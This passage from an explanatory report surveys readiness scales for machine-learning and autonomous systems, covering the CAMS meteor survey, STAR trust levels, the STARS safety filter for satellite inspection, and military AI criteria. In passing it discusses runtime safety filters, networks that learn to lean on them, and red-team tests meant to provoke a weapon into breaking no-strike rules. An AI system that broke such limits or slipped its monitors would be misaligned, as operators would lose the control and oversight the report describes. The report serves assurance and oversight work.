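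Their chart for cleaning robots, for example, put robots that do one simple job, such as vacuuming a floor, at TRL 9 in 2020. Robots that also had to handle household objects, for example to fold laundry, were at TRL 3, and a robot that could do most of the housework was at TRL 1. Saying "cleaning robots are at TRL 9" would have been true of a product in the shops but badly misleading about the technology as a whole.

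Martínez-Plumed and colleagues placed each point according to what the best research team or company could do in 2020, reasoning that others quickly copy digital technology. A panel of 16 specialists reviewed the ratings. Vertical bars on the charts mark doubtful cases. The report calls the panel independent, but 14 of its members worked for the European Commission or the Universitat Politècnica de València, which also employed the three authors.

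The chart for self-driving cars has dated noticeably. It uses the standard levels of driving automation in place of a true scale of generality:

| Driving automation | TRL in 2020 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Help with either steering or braking | 9 |
| Help with both, under the driver's full attention | 9 |
| Car drives itself in some conditions, with a driver ready to take over | 8 in the text, 5 to 7 in the chart's caption |
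| Car handles the whole journey in limited conditions | 5 to 7 |
| Car needs no human attention at all | 1 to 3 |

At the time, Waymo was testing cars for limited conditions, such as areas with dry weather. It has since carried paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. That is TRL 9 for those areas, two or more levels above the 2020 rating. Giving the same rating to a car that can drive anywhere would require evidence from other roads and climates. Such a chart therefore needs a date as well as a level of generality.

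Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also consider a flat curve more promising than one with a steep drop, because a steep drop may mean that progress requires a new scientific idea. But they acknowledge that both axes only rank levels and that dividing one level of generality into several can flatten a curve. A steep drop may therefore result only from leaving intermediate levels out of the chart.

The charts have no separate axis for data, but generality matters for data too. A technology's level of generality defines what its readiness rating covers, roughly as a stated purpose does for a dataset in band A. If the airline combined a model rating for one type of pump with a data rating for every part of the aircraft, the lower of the two ratings would not describe either the pump system or the whole-aircraft system. The airline should choose the scope first, then rate both the model and the data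 for it.

### Problem and data before technology

Under the minimum rule, poor data limit a project's rating but don't stop anyone from building the model. Müller, Roth and Kreimeyer (2026), in *Reframing AI readiness*, put more weight on the order of the work. They argue that projects with mature technology often fail because the team framed the problem badly or had poor data at the start. They analysed earlier readiness models and used the results to develop a use-case-centred scale, which links the readiness of the problem, the data and the technology through planning and implementation.

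According to *RAIL*, this scale has 11 levels, and a team must frame the problem in the terms of its field, audit the data and deal with compliance before technical implementation. The airline would have to decide what counts as a pump failure, how early a warning must come and what the planners would do with it. It would then have to audit the smaller company's records. The team would find the ambiguous blank boxes before anyone had spent a year on a model, and the airline might avoid having a model at level 7 while its data was still at level 4.

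Strict prerequisites could also delay useful discoveries, whereas MLTRL allows small experiments as early as level 1. In a week's work on 200 repair records, the airline might learn that mechanics' notes predict failures better than the official fault codes do, and change the problem it is trying to solve. If it had to complete a full audit first, it might check the wrong columns. A short experiment before the audit would avoid this, as long as nobody counted its results as progress towards a product.

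## How have space programmes used these scales?

The best-documented use of MLTRL in a space project is a survey of meteors. The survey's machine-learning software runs on the ground, so a mistake can't damage a spacecraft. In 2022, American agencies proposed a different scale for autonomy in space, the Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness (STAR) levels. Nobody appears to have published a STAR rating of a system that has flown.

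### Meteors, aircraft and cats

The Cameras for Allsky Meteor Surveillance (CAMS) project maps meteor showers with low-light video cameras. When cameras in different places film the same meteor, scientists can triangulate its path and calculate its orbit. NASA began funding the project in 2010, and the network has since spread to 16 countries, according to *AI-Enhanced Data Processing and Discovery Crowd Sourcing for Meteor Shower Mapping* (Ganju, Hatua and colleagues, 2023).

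At first, scientists collected hard disks from the cameras and decided for each streak whether it was a meteor or something else, such as a plane or a bird. In 2017 a team at the Frontier Development Lab, which applies AI to problems for NASA and ESA, set out to automate this. Lavin and colleagues later told the project's story level by level:

| MLTRL level | Work | Part played by reviewers and users |
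|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study of how meteors differ on video from satellites, clouds, aircraft lights and the eyes of cats peering into the cameras | Reviewers discussed the results, and the paperwork raised privacy questions early |
| 2–3 | A rough version of the whole pipeline, then better parts | Regular reviews gave quick feedback |
| 4 | First models trained on difficult real data | Reviewers asked for comparisons with simpler methods and helped with unbalanced data |
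| 5 | A public website showing the previous night's meteors | Visitors could check the model's answers |
| 6 | A better model and a second version of the website | Users asked for features such as constellations and zoom |
| 7 | Connection to older CAMS software and to code from volunteers | The team scored its tests and kept a checklist of metamorphic relations |
| 8 | Trial of active learning | The team sent this feature back to level 7 |
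| 9 | Monitoring for drift | Scientists check doubtful detections |

The level 4 reviewers helped the team with class imbalance, which arises when some kinds of example greatly outnumber others. If only one streak in 50 were a meteor, a program that never reported a meteor would be right 98% of the time but would find no meteors. Lavin and colleagues think the team would probably have missed the remedies for class imbalance without reviewers from other fields, but they also report that the level 1 work had already produced some strategies for it.

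The trial at level 8 used active learning to draw on more of the CAMS archive, only a small part of which people had labelled. In active learning, a model picks out the unlabelled examples it would learn most from, usually so that people can label those first. Here the process supplied provisional "weak" labels, which let the models learn from a decade of unlabelled data and raised their scores slightly. The team moved active learning back to level 7 to develop it for the next version, and went ahead with everything else. Under the minimum rule, keeping active learning in the release would have held the whole system at level 7.

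After deployment, the team watched for changes in weather, smoke and cloud. At the stations in Australia and New Zealand, the model misclassified fireflies and other insects as meteors. A good score on Californian video would not have revealed this problem, so the model needs to be tested at each new site.

Lavin and colleagues report that automation made the work "orders of magnitude" more efficient, that the camera network grew sixfold and that CAMS discovered ten new meteor showers. That growth matches eMeteorNews' *New CAMS website presentation* (2022), which reports three sites at the start and 19 by 2022. Automation probably made the growth practical, since interns and volunteers had been checking thousands of possible meteors by hand. But more cameras in more countries would find more showers however people sorted the video. Lavin and colleagues give no error rates for the model, and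 none of these results shows what the readiness levels added to the automation.

### Did the team use the levels at the time?

The SETI Institute dates the first automated CAMS pipeline to 2017, three years before the first publication on MLTRL, and describes yearly improvements after that. It says that in 2021 a team improved the model and built a portal for viewing meteors from all over the world. Lavin and colleagues place the first portal at level 5 and the connection to the existing CAMS system at level 7. If both accounts mean the same portal, CAMS had relied on automated processing for about four years before the project completed level 5.

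That order is consistent with somebody sorting the project's history into levels afterwards. Alternatively, the 2021 portal may have been the second version, or the team may have put an early pipeline into use and taken a later one through the levels properly. Two people close to CAMS, Siddha Ganju and James Parr of the Frontier Development Lab, co-wrote the MLTRL article, so the team could have worked from an unpublished draft. However, the Lab has measured its research projects with NASA's ordinary TRLs.

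The article does not reproduce a dated TRL Card or notes from any review for CAMS, either of which would help considerably to show how the levels guided the work. It is therefore better evidence of what the team built than of how the team used the levels. The people reporting the success had also helped to write the scale, as in the other MLTRL case studies.

*Deploying artificial intelligence capabilities by hybridizing a neural network on a satellite* (2023) cites MLTRL on the particular challenges of machine learning. However, there seems to be no public record of a satellite's model going through the MLTRL reviews.

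### Four aspects of readiness

CAMS scientists can recheck a doubtful meteor the next morning, but a spacecraft near Mars may have to act before a question could reach Earth. The American space agencies set up a joint forum in 2015 to find work they could share, and in 2019 the forum created a subgroup on trusted autonomy. *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy* (Jones, Stafford and colleagues, 2021) sets out three recommendations from the forum: the agencies should share records of things that go wrong in space, build trust between developers and operators, and create a safe place to test autonomous systems.

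The subgroup later produced the STAR levels. Hobbs and colleagues, who wrote them up, came from the Air Force, NASA, the National Reconnaissance Office (which runs American spy satellites) and two non-profit research organisations. The levels apply to any space system with some authority to make its own decisions, whether or not it learns from data. Choosing which data to send to Earth counts as such a decision, so the cloud classifier from the first section would qualify.

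Each of the nine levels has requirements for four aspects of the system. Assurance is the evidence that it behaves correctly. Context covers its role and the setting in which it has to work. Implementation is the state of the code, and operations is how well people can work with it. Three of the levels show how the requirements grow:

| Aspect | Level 2 | Level 5 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | A list of performance measures and safety concerns | Real-time tests with highly realistic inputs | Success in all formal tests, including stress tests |
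| Context | Simulations with simple models or perfect data | Firm figures for the computing power, memory and data it needs | Integration into the system that will use it |
| Implementation | Code for researchers only | Prototypes of all algorithms | Finished algorithms and interfaces |
| Operations | A list of users' concerns | An interface that shows operators how the system reaches its decisions | Tests showing that operators can understand and direct it |

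On Hobbs and colleagues' scale, a team with excellent code but no usable interface would have trouble claiming level 5. Level 9 is stricter than TRL 9 because it requires successful operation in several programmes. At level 9, the team must monitor the system, especially if it keeps learning, but Hobbs and colleagues leave open what should happen to its rating when it changes. Their scale has no equivalent of MLTRL's rule that a changed component must go back to an earlier level.

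### Why trust gets its own scale

The second part of the proposal is a separate nine-step scale for human trust. At trust levels 1 and 2, only the designer has to find the system acceptable and understandable. A tester must agree in one set of conditions at level 3 and in several at level 4, including some that could cause errors. An operator has to be satisfied in a simulation at level 5, in a relevant environment at level 6 and in the operational environment at level 7. Level 8 adds varied conditions, including those known to cause errors, and level 9 requires the whole community of operators to accept the system.

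Hobbs and colleagues distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is a system's actual competence for the authority it has. People often assume at first that a machine is perfect, then quickly lose confidence when it makes an error. Hobbs and colleagues cite a study in which a pilot said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch off an automatic system and lose its benefits.

AEGIS, a program that chooses rocks for Mars rovers to examine, shows why a single readiness level may not be enough. It had already aimed a camera on the rover Opportunity when NASA introduced it on Curiosity to aim a laser that can vaporise rock and could hit the rover itself. Dickinson, Grouchy and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* that much of the software was the same, which reassured the engineers. But most of the laser's team had not worked on Opportunity,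 so the developers had to convince them separately. The developers added new checks inside AEGIS and kept all the existing protections. Once, after a fault left the camera pointing at the sky, AEGIS found no rocks and stopped without firing the laser.

Plotting the two scales against each other shows two ways that trust can fail to match a system's maturity. Overconfidence is high trust in an immature system, which may lead people to give it a critical job too early. If they have too little trust in a mature system, which is underconfidence, they may leave a useful tool idle. Dickinson and colleagues regard underconfidence mainly as a waste of resources, while overconfidence raises the risk of failure.

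The square is useful as a warning but hard to use as a measurement, because both scales only rank their levels. A readiness of 6 and a trust level of 5 need not be out of balance. The definitions also make overconfidence difficult to record. To reach trust level 8, operators must have seen the system in varied conditions, including those in which it makes mistakes, which is hard to arrange for an immature system. The scale measures how well people have tested their trust, so an operator who trusts a new system simply because it looks impressive doesn't raise its trust level. To find misplaced trust, a team would also have to ask operators how far they would rely on the system.

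### A docking that nobody has flown

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate both scales with a hypothetical satellite that has to approach and dock with another. Its controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives rewards for good results. Collision is a real danger in such manoeuvres. In 2005 a NASA spacecraft called DART, which followed pre-programmed instructions, hit the satellite it was supposed to approach.

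| Level | Readiness in the example | Trust in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company chooses the task and considers reinforcement learning | The design seems reasonable to the designer |
| 2 | The network learns to dock a satellite modelled as a single point | The simulated results match the designer's expectations |
| 3 | The simulation adds the satellite's rotation, and the team compares safety systems | Simulated tests are acceptable |
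| 4 | A detailed simulation includes the forces of contact, and operators watch demonstrations | A tester accepts the results under several conditions |
| 5 | A stand-in for the satellite performs the task on the ground, with a processor like the one for flight | An operator accepts the ground demonstration |
| 6 | The team tests the software on the actual flight hardware | Operators accept its performance on that hardware |
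| 7 | The satellite flies, but practises with a target that exists only in a computer on Earth | Operators accept it for planned tasks in orbit |
| 8 | Two real satellites dock, separate and repeat the task from other angles and in other light | An operator accepts it for varied tasks, including inspection |
| 9 | The system has succeeded in several programmes | Operators ask for it |

The most useful idea here is to introduce the dangers in stages. At level 7 the satellite uses real sensors and thrusters in real sunlight, but no target is present, so it can't collide with one. At level 8 the network plans its actions for each phase of the approach and carries them out only if the operators approve.

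The example sets no pass marks, so a company that followed it would still have to decide how many dockings to attempt at level 8 and how many failures to accept. Hobbs and colleagues call the levels a starting point for discussion and ask readers to report good and bad experiences with them.

### The STARS programme

The Air Force Research Laboratory has since worked on almost the same problem in a three-year programme with a similar name, Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS). *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The main task is a hypothetical mission in which one or more satellites fly around another to inspect it. A neural network chooses the movements, and a separate program called run time assurance checks each command before the thrusters receive it.

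In the programme's main version, this safety filter solves a small optimisation problem:

chosen command = the command u that minimises |u − requested command|², as long as u satisfies every safety rule

The filter therefore leaves safe commands alone and changes unsafe ones as little as possible. Suppose a rule limits the satellite's speed to 0.2 metres per second, plus 0.002 for every metre of distance from its target. At 100 metres, the limit is 0.4 metres per second. If the network's commands would keep the speed at 0.4 as the satellite gets closer, the filter adds just enough braking to stay below the falling limit. The team's filter handled 14 constraints together, including rules on temperature, battery charge and keeping sensitive instruments away from the Sun.

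Networks trained with the filter on could come to rely on it to take over in risky situations. Penalising the network each time the filter intervened during training reduced this problem. A readiness rating for a network with its filter is therefore weak evidence of the network's readiness on its own, and a team that replaced the filter would have to test the network again with the new one.

The team tested its software on small drones that moved like satellites in a laboratory. It also ran the networks and most versions of the filter on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, where each calculation took less than two milliseconds. These tests resemble the evidence for STAR level 5, whose definition mentions drones as possible stand-ins for spacecraft.

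But the programme's report assigns the system no STAR level and leaves that to further research, even though the scale's lead author also led the report. Part of the difficulty is that the team had not yet studied whether the operators' interface, designed with help from members of the Space Force, gave operators an accurate sense of when to trust the network. Without such a study, nobody could properly claim trust level 5 or above. AFRL's *Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Spacecraft (STARS)* (2024), a fact sheet on the programme, gives no readiness level either.

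### Planned levels for a robot arm on the Moon

Dickinson and colleagues do attach numbers to their plan for certifying autonomous robots on the Moon. The robot passes through several phases, in which people gradually hand over control:

| Phase | Who is in control | TRL | Trust level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Engineers test the robot on the ground | Not stated | 4 |
| I | People on Earth, with software that monitors and advises | 6–8 | 1–4 |
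| II | The software, with people who approve or stop its actions | 6–8 | 5–6 |
| III | The software, with occasional checks by people | 7–8 | 7–8 |
| After certification in many environments | The software | 9 | 9 |

These are targets for a future system, not ratings of an existing one. They use only half of the STAR proposal, its trust scale, and pair it with ordinary TRLs. The trust levels seem to reflect how much control the software has in each phase more than how much evidence people have about it, since the software leaves phase 0 at level 4 but starts phase I at a level as low as 1.

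The plan sensibly limits certification to the environment in which the team tested the robot. If a second rover arrives or astronauts begin working nearby, the team must work out which tasks the change affects and test those again. The rating therefore applies to a named environment, as Héder wanted for information technology in general.

Dickinson and colleagues apply the method to a planned construction mission, in which a robot arm on a fixed lander would dig up lunar soil and pack it into containers. People would operate the arm until the main mission was complete, and then the software would take over. Nobody would be near the arm, so the plan requires at least ten trials for most tasks.

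Ten trials can show whether the arm usually works, but they can't establish high reliability. If a task has a failure probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Even if the arm failed 25% of the time, it would have about a 6% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. After ten successes, the team could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 26%. Dickinson and colleagues suggest 99.7% success as a possible standard for a mission, but the arm would need nearly 1,000 successes without a failure to demonstrate that with the same confidence. They recognise that riskier missions need more trials, and simulations can supply many of them, but only to the extent that the simulator behaves like the Moon.

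### Ordinary TRLs in practice

The documented ratings of autonomous systems that have flown use NASA's original scale. Hobbs and colleagues give one in their 2022 paper for the program that guided the rover Perseverance to its landing site by comparing pictures of the ground with a map. At TRL 3, its developers began with images from earlier Mars landings. At level 4 they used data from a research rocket, and at level 6 they used helicopter flights over varied landscapes. At level 7 they flew the system on a rocket that could land upright. The system reached level 9 in 2021, when it helped the rover land within five metres of its target.

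A navigation program for NASA's Orion spacecraft, which calculates the craft's position from pictures if it loses contact with Earth, went from TRL 3 to 8. The developers planned to reach level 9 on the Artemis I flight around the Moon, and the STARS report records a successful demonstration on that flight in 2022. Both programs use conventional image processing rather than learning from examples, so they show that TRL can work for autonomy, but not whether it works for learned systems.

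ESA has also funded machine-learning work under the ordinary scale. In *Hybrid Edge-Cloud AI Accelerated Astrometric Reduction Pipeline* (2022), Caceres, Salazar and colleagues aimed to raise the TRL of a mission that would use deep learning to help track objects in orbit.

### European guidance on qualification

A readiness level records that a system has passed its tests, but engineers also need to know which tests a learned system should pass. In Europe, choosing those tests was the more urgent problem. In *Handbook*, a talk at an ESA event, Brauer (2021) explained that the ECSS rules on software quality suited programs that follow fixed instructions, and that engineers could not use them to qualify AI for critical uses. A working group began to write guidance that year. ESA's slides on the group's progress, titled *Machine Learning Qualification Handbook*, list members from Airbus, ESA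 and the French and German space agencies, among others.

The result was ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024). It gives advice on choosing and checking data, training and testing models, and placing a model inside a "safety cage", where conventional software limits what the model can do, like the safety filter in STARS. The handbook's stated scope covers methods and does not mention a readiness scale. A team could use its advice to gather evidence for an MLTRL or STAR review, but would have to match the advice to the review's requirements itself.

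The European handbook concentrates on supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without labels. It therefore suits the cloud classifier, but it gives the least advice on systems that learn from rewards, like the docking network in the STAR example.

ECSS handbooks support ECSS standards but are not standards themselves. In this handbook, ECSS acknowledged that neither ESA nor the other space agencies had yet finished a standard for qualifying AI. A document chart from ECSS (2025) lists a machine-learning standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, but the listing doesn't prove that the standard is in force. ESA has also run a project to extend the handbook, with trials on finding faults in satellite data, navigating by camera and observing the Earth.

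## How have defence programmes used these scales?

The US armed forces rate new technology on the ordinary TRL scale, and the law requires evidence equivalent to TRL 6 for their largest programmes. In 2025 the Pentagon also adopted a scale for how ready a technology is for the people who will use it. The AI Readiness Level, a scale for AI in national security, is still a proposal, and its designers tried it on hypothetical systems.

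### How a rating affects a purchase

A major American weapons programme must pass Milestone B before it can begin full engineering development. By law, the official who makes that decision must certify that the programme's technology has worked in a relevant environment, or issue a waiver. The Department of Defense's 2023 guidebook, which is advisory, equates this standard with TRL 6 and expects TRL 7 by Milestone C, when production can begin. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the government, links to a newer edition of the guidebook, dated February 2025, in its *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026).

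One of the Department's examples of a critical technology is a neural network that identifies unexploded bombs and shells. Suppose the Army wants to put such a network in a vehicle that clears roads. Under the 2023 guidebook, the assessment would go roughly like this:

1. The programme manager lists the critical technologies, meaning those that the vehicle depends on and that are new or have a new use.
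2. A team of independent experts, usually three to five, suggests changes to the list.
3. The manager supplies test results. The experts give each technology a TRL, ask for more evidence or, in unusual cases, conclude that they can't rate it.
4. The Pentagon's head of research and engineering reviews the report and advises the official who will make the decision.
5. That official approves the programme, postpones it or grants a waiver.

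A low rating doesn't have to end the project. The Army could choose an older detector, pay for further development or relax its requirements, for instance by having the network flag suspicious objects for a soldier to check. The experts' independence matters because contractors competing for money can be too optimistic about their technology, as the Department warns.

A rating also goes out of date. There is no official time limit, but experts generally consider a rating valid for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes. If the Army retrained the network a month after the review, the TRL would describe a model that the vehicle no longer used.

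Many purchases don't go through these milestones at all. The Department has six routes for buying things, and its advice on readiness assessments differs between them:

| Route | Typical purchase | Readiness assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Major capability | Large military systems with a long life | Legally required for the biggest programmes |
| Urgent capability | Equipment that troops need within two years | Only if it includes new, unassessed technology |
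| Middle tier | Prototypes or proven systems within about five years | A shorter version if the technology or its setting is new |
| Software | Programs with frequent releases | Worth considering early in planning |
| Business systems | Software for administration | Rarely necessary |
| Services | Work by private companies | Only if the work depends on unproven technology |

The Army's vehicle might therefore face the legal test, while a team that bought the same network separately as software might not.

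In discussing rapid purchases of existing equipment, the Department gives the example of a vehicle developed for the desert, which might need a fresh assessment before the Army sends it to the jungle. The same applies to learned systems, and Browne and Bailey point out that an image recognition model trained mostly on desert pictures may perform poorly among trees.

### Official advice on machine learning

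The Department of Defense calls AI and machine learning "a rich source of novel (and often critical)" technologies. For aircraft and ground vehicles, it suggests asking whether the controls depend on new AI software and whether the vehicle can operate without human intervention. For autonomous systems in general, it also suggests asking whether users would have to develop "unprecedented trust".

These questions help put a neural network on the list of critical technologies. Evaluators then rate it with the same 2023 definitions as any other software. The Department's advice on the "data environment" covers formats, transfer rates and delays. An evaluator could check all of these for the bomb detector without discovering that every training picture showed dry ground and that the network misses shells half buried in mud.

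The Department of Defense (2025) addresses the problem more directly in a separate guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems. It warns that evaluators can't easily generalise from particular tests, because small changes in the input can alter a model's answers, which also depend on the training data in complicated ways. Developers also change these systems quickly. The department recommends involving testers early in development. Evaluators now have official advice on how to gather evidence about a learned system, but under the 2023 TRL definitions they must still decide for themselves which level that evidence supports.

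The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has written its own manual for all government agencies, the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020). The guide has a chapter on software and reprints TRL definitions from four agencies, but has no chapter or table on machine learning.

On 1 August 2025, the Pentagon adopted a standard for human readiness levels, which measure whether a technology is ready for the people who operate it. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), the department previously had no comparable way to measure this.

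### Does immature technology cause overruns?

The best-known evidence for these reviews comes from GAO's *Best Practices*, a 1999 study for a Senate subcommittee. GAO examined how the maturity of new technology affected the products that relied on it, and compared the Pentagon's methods with those of leading companies. Its 2020 guide reprints the results for four products:

| Product | TRLs of its new technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
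|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-tank munition | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford's Jaguar car | 8, 8 | None | None |

The products that started with technology at level 6 or above had no overruns, which fits the official thresholds. But both of the troubled products were weapons with five new technologies each, while the successful ones were commercial products with one or two, so the type of customer or the number of new technologies might explain much of the difference. GAO also notes that changes in the Comanche's scope, funding and pace added to its cost and delay.

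Four products is a very small sample. If two of them had overrun for reasons unrelated to the maturity of their technology, there would still have been a one in six chance that they were the two with the least mature technology. The table also can't show how much difference a single level makes. The anti-tank munition started with lower levels than the Comanche but had smaller overruns.

The Army's later Future Combat Systems programme was to consist of 14 weapon systems and an information network. When the programme was halfway through its planned schedule and budget, after five years and $12 billion, 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. It was cancelled in 2011, which GAO blames on immature technology, cost, the acquisition strategy and weak oversight.

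This is a reasonable argument for testing technology before building a large programme around it. It is weaker evidence for any particular readiness threshold, and it doesn't show whether a special scale for machine learning would prevent overruns.

Assessments can also help a programme before a formal decision. In October 2018 the Navy hired two companies to demonstrate technology for a new radar jammer, to be carried in a pod under an aircraft. An independent Navy team assessed both prototypes in July 2019, and the Navy used the ratings to decide how to buy the jammer. They suggested that the technology was mature enough for the five-year "middle tier" route, which the programme proposed to take.

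In a review of missile defence, GAO found that the Missile Defense Agency had no plans for an independent assessment of the technology in its Glide Phase Interceptor, a missile meant to shoot down hypersonic weapons in the middle of their flight. GAO judged the technological risks to be considerable, and noted that the plan went against a Pentagon directive with which the agency had aligned the project.

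### Algorithms and software

Missile defence also shows why people might want a separate rating for algorithms, one of the additions to TRL that Hobbs and colleagues list. The Missile Defense Agency uses a package called AOC to classify objects in flight despite an enemy's countermeasures. According to a copy of an agency notice on BidNet Direct, AOC contains 37 algorithms, uses machine learning and needs no changes to the radar hardware. The radar could therefore keep the same TRL even if its classifications changed.

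In the next version, the agency wants to be able to reconfigure AOC for new threats without going back to the developer for "software updates, assessments, or other modifications". This would save time when an enemy changes tactics. The agency would also need its own tests, because the developer's evidence would apply only to the configurations it had tried. Anyone assigning a readiness level to the algorithms would have to state the configuration as well as the version.

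DefenseScoop reported that the agency asked potential suppliers which classification algorithms they had developed and what types of data they had worked with. The answers could help an evaluator, but a supplier's experience with similar data is not a rating of its algorithms.

TMaF, a framework that MITRE helped to develop, is meant to move new technology from development into military use. It combines TRL with four other ratings, which cover manufacturing, buyers' commitment, a funded military requirement and troops' willingness to adopt the technology. Early users gave mostly positive feedback, according to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). But one software team found that the manufacturing levels did not suit agile development, in which programmers release frequent small updates.

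The top three of the Department of Defense's ten manufacturing levels require a pilot production line, low-rate production and then full-rate production. Copying a finished program costs almost nothing, so meeting these requirements is little evidence that the next update will work. The framework's developers planned additions for software by autumn 2025, and MITRE's 2026 packet lists a software readiness level as "coming soon".

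### Five criteria for military AI

*A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) modifies TRL for AI in national security. When the researchers applied the modified scale to hypothetical systems, those with a high TRL often fell short on criteria specific to AI. The exercise shows how the two scales can disagree, but not how often real military systems have such weaknesses, because the researchers could choose the weaknesses of their hypothetical systems.

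Browne and Bailey described the criteria in more detail in 2025. Browne is an Air Force test pilot who manages development programmes at the Pentagon, and Bailey heads a department at the National Intelligence University. They say their views are not official policy.

| Criterion | Question for the evaluators | Possible evidence | Difficulty that Browne and Bailey admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Does the system keep to its commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement? | Attempts to provoke forbidden actions, expert review of its behaviour | People may disagree about what is aligned enough |
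| Justified confidence | Do the tests give good reason to trust it? | Error rates under many conditions, including work with human operators | Thorough testing is slow and expensive |
| Governance | Can the organisation oversee and correct it? | Independent audits, records of model versions, a way to shut it down | Procedures can become box-ticking |
| Data readiness | Do the data suit the mission? | Statistics on the range of the data, tests on realistic cases | Some combat data are scarce or secret |
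| Human readiness | Can people use it properly? | Training records, exercises, surveys of users | Judgements can be subjective |

Browne and Bailey's example for alignment is a munition that circles while it looks for a target. It must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires, even if breaking them would let it destroy more targets. They suggest that a system might pass if extensive testing produced no violations of such limits. If 300 missions drawn at random from those expected produced no violation, evaluators could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. Experts who deliberately try to make the system misbehave are more likely to find a rare flaw, but their tests aren't a random sample, so evaluators can't use them to estimate the violation rate in this way.

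Justified confidence depends on what the system will do. Browne and Bailey ask whether a 5% error rate, perhaps higher in unusual conditions, would be tolerable, and note that the answer may be different for a system that gives recommendations than for one that controls a lethal weapon. They also suggest using mathematical proof for some components, for example to guarantee that a weapon never fires unless its classifier is more than 99% confident that the target is hostile. Such a proof would help guard against programming errors, but the classifier could still be very confident and wrong. If it gave an unfamiliar civilian lorry a 99.5% chance of being hostile, the weapon could fire without breaking the rule.

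Governance applies both before and after testing. Evaluators would check that someone monitors the system and that operators can report problems. They would also read the contract, because the military can't inspect or update a model without the necessary rights. Browne and Bailey propose a review board for each programme and a "safety case", which is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. To prevent box-ticking, they want concrete indicators, such as a certificate from an independent test organisation.

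Their data criterion, like Lawrence's band A, depends on the intended use. A drone trained on summer pictures would get a low rating for winter operations, and a system trained mainly in simulations might get a moderate one until its developers had checked it on real data.

Human readiness has been the criterion closest to official policy since the Pentagon's decision of August 2025. Evaluators would look for operators who trust the system too much or too little. They can use surveys to check whether users know its error rates, and exercises to check whether users notice its mistakes. Training requires the real system or a good simulator, so this rating may lag behind the others. Browne and Bailey would accept trained key staff and basic procedures for a first deployment, with more training to follow.

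The criteria overlap. An image recogniser that fails at dusk probably has too few dusk pictures in its training data, so it would lose marks for both data readiness and justified confidence. Browne and Bailey require a satisfactory result on every criterion, so this overlap doesn't affect the final decision, whereas averaging the five ratings would count the flaw twice.

### Where is the pass mark?

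Browne and Bailey give each criterion a "minimum acceptable standard" but leave evaluators or commanders to decide what that is. Systems that generate text, for example, can produce plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations. Browne and Bailey would reject a system that did this in 10% of trials until its developers had reduced the rate to an acceptable level. They mention that having the model look up information before it answers reduced the rate to 0.1% in tests, but they don't say whether 1% would have been good enough.

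If an intelligence assistant produced 2,000 statements a day, an error rate of 1% would mean 20 false statements a day, and 0.1% would mean two. Analysts might be able to check every statement in a short report, but not in a thousand reports.

It makes sense to vary the threshold by mission, since a mistake in a supply forecast usually does less harm than a mistake about a target. But a programme that sets its threshold after seeing the test results can choose one that the system has already passed. Setting each mission's threshold before the tests begin would avoid this.

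Exceptions make the pass mark even less certain. Browne and Bailey would sometimes let a system into service with one criterion only partly met, if the need was urgent and commanders knew about the shortfall. They think a low score for alignment or justified confidence should stop deployment, but they don't define "low". For now, then, the proposal works better as a list of things to investigate than as a scale for comparing results across programmes.

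### Would more gates delay useful systems?

Browne and Bailey accept that their reviews would take time, because they involve many simulated missions and an ethics review or outside audit can delay approval, but they argue that failure in combat could do far more harm than the delay. They would also match the effort to the risk, with a light review for a logistics program and a full one for an autonomous weapon. In wartime the military could use faster procedures that kept the essential checks, and automatic tests could run again whenever developers changed the model.

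This is a strong reply for weapons that might attack the wrong people. It is less convincing for systems that protect people, because delaying those can cost lives too. Extra testing is worthwhile if

reduction in the chance of a serious flaw × harm from the flaw > harm from the delay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Army's bomb-detecting network would prevent two casualties a month. Delaying it three months for extra tests would then lead to six more casualties. If the tests reduced the chance of a serious flaw from 25% to 5%, and such a flaw would cause 40 casualties before anyone noticed it, they would prevent eight casualties on average, so the delay would be worthwhile. If soldiers would notice the flaw after 20 casualties, the tests would prevent only four on average, and the delay would do more harm than good.

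Browne and Bailey allow deployment with restrictions, such as a ban on using a system in conditions where it performs badly. The Army could therefore start using the network on dry roads, alongside the existing detectors, while testing continued for mud and snow. Soldiers would get some of the benefit early, provided they kept up their other checks even when the network found nothing.

GAO's figures on overruns suggest that programmes can lose time by starting development with immature technology, which supports reviewing data and test methods early. But the figures concern the start of development, so they can't show whether another review just before deployment saves time overall. Browne and Bailey recommend trying their criteria on pilot programmes but don't estimate how long the reviews would take. A pilot could record the time taken and any serious faults that the ordinary tests had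 missed.

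## How well do the definitions separate one level from the next?

The largest American weapons programmes need evidence equivalent to TRL 6 before full development can begin. Under such a rule, a single step on the scale can hold up a programme worth billions of dollars, so it matters whether two careful assessors would put the same technology on the same side of the line. A good boundary between two levels should pass four tests:

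- The definition names evidence that an assessor can observe, such as a test result or a signed document.
- The same facts can't support both the claim that a system has reached the higher level and the claim that it hasn't.
- The higher level requires more than the lower one in some respect, and less in none.
- Assessors who work independently give the same rating.

A reader can check a scale's wording for evidence, overlap and rising demands. Finding out whether assessors agree takes an experiment.

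### When the data stay the same

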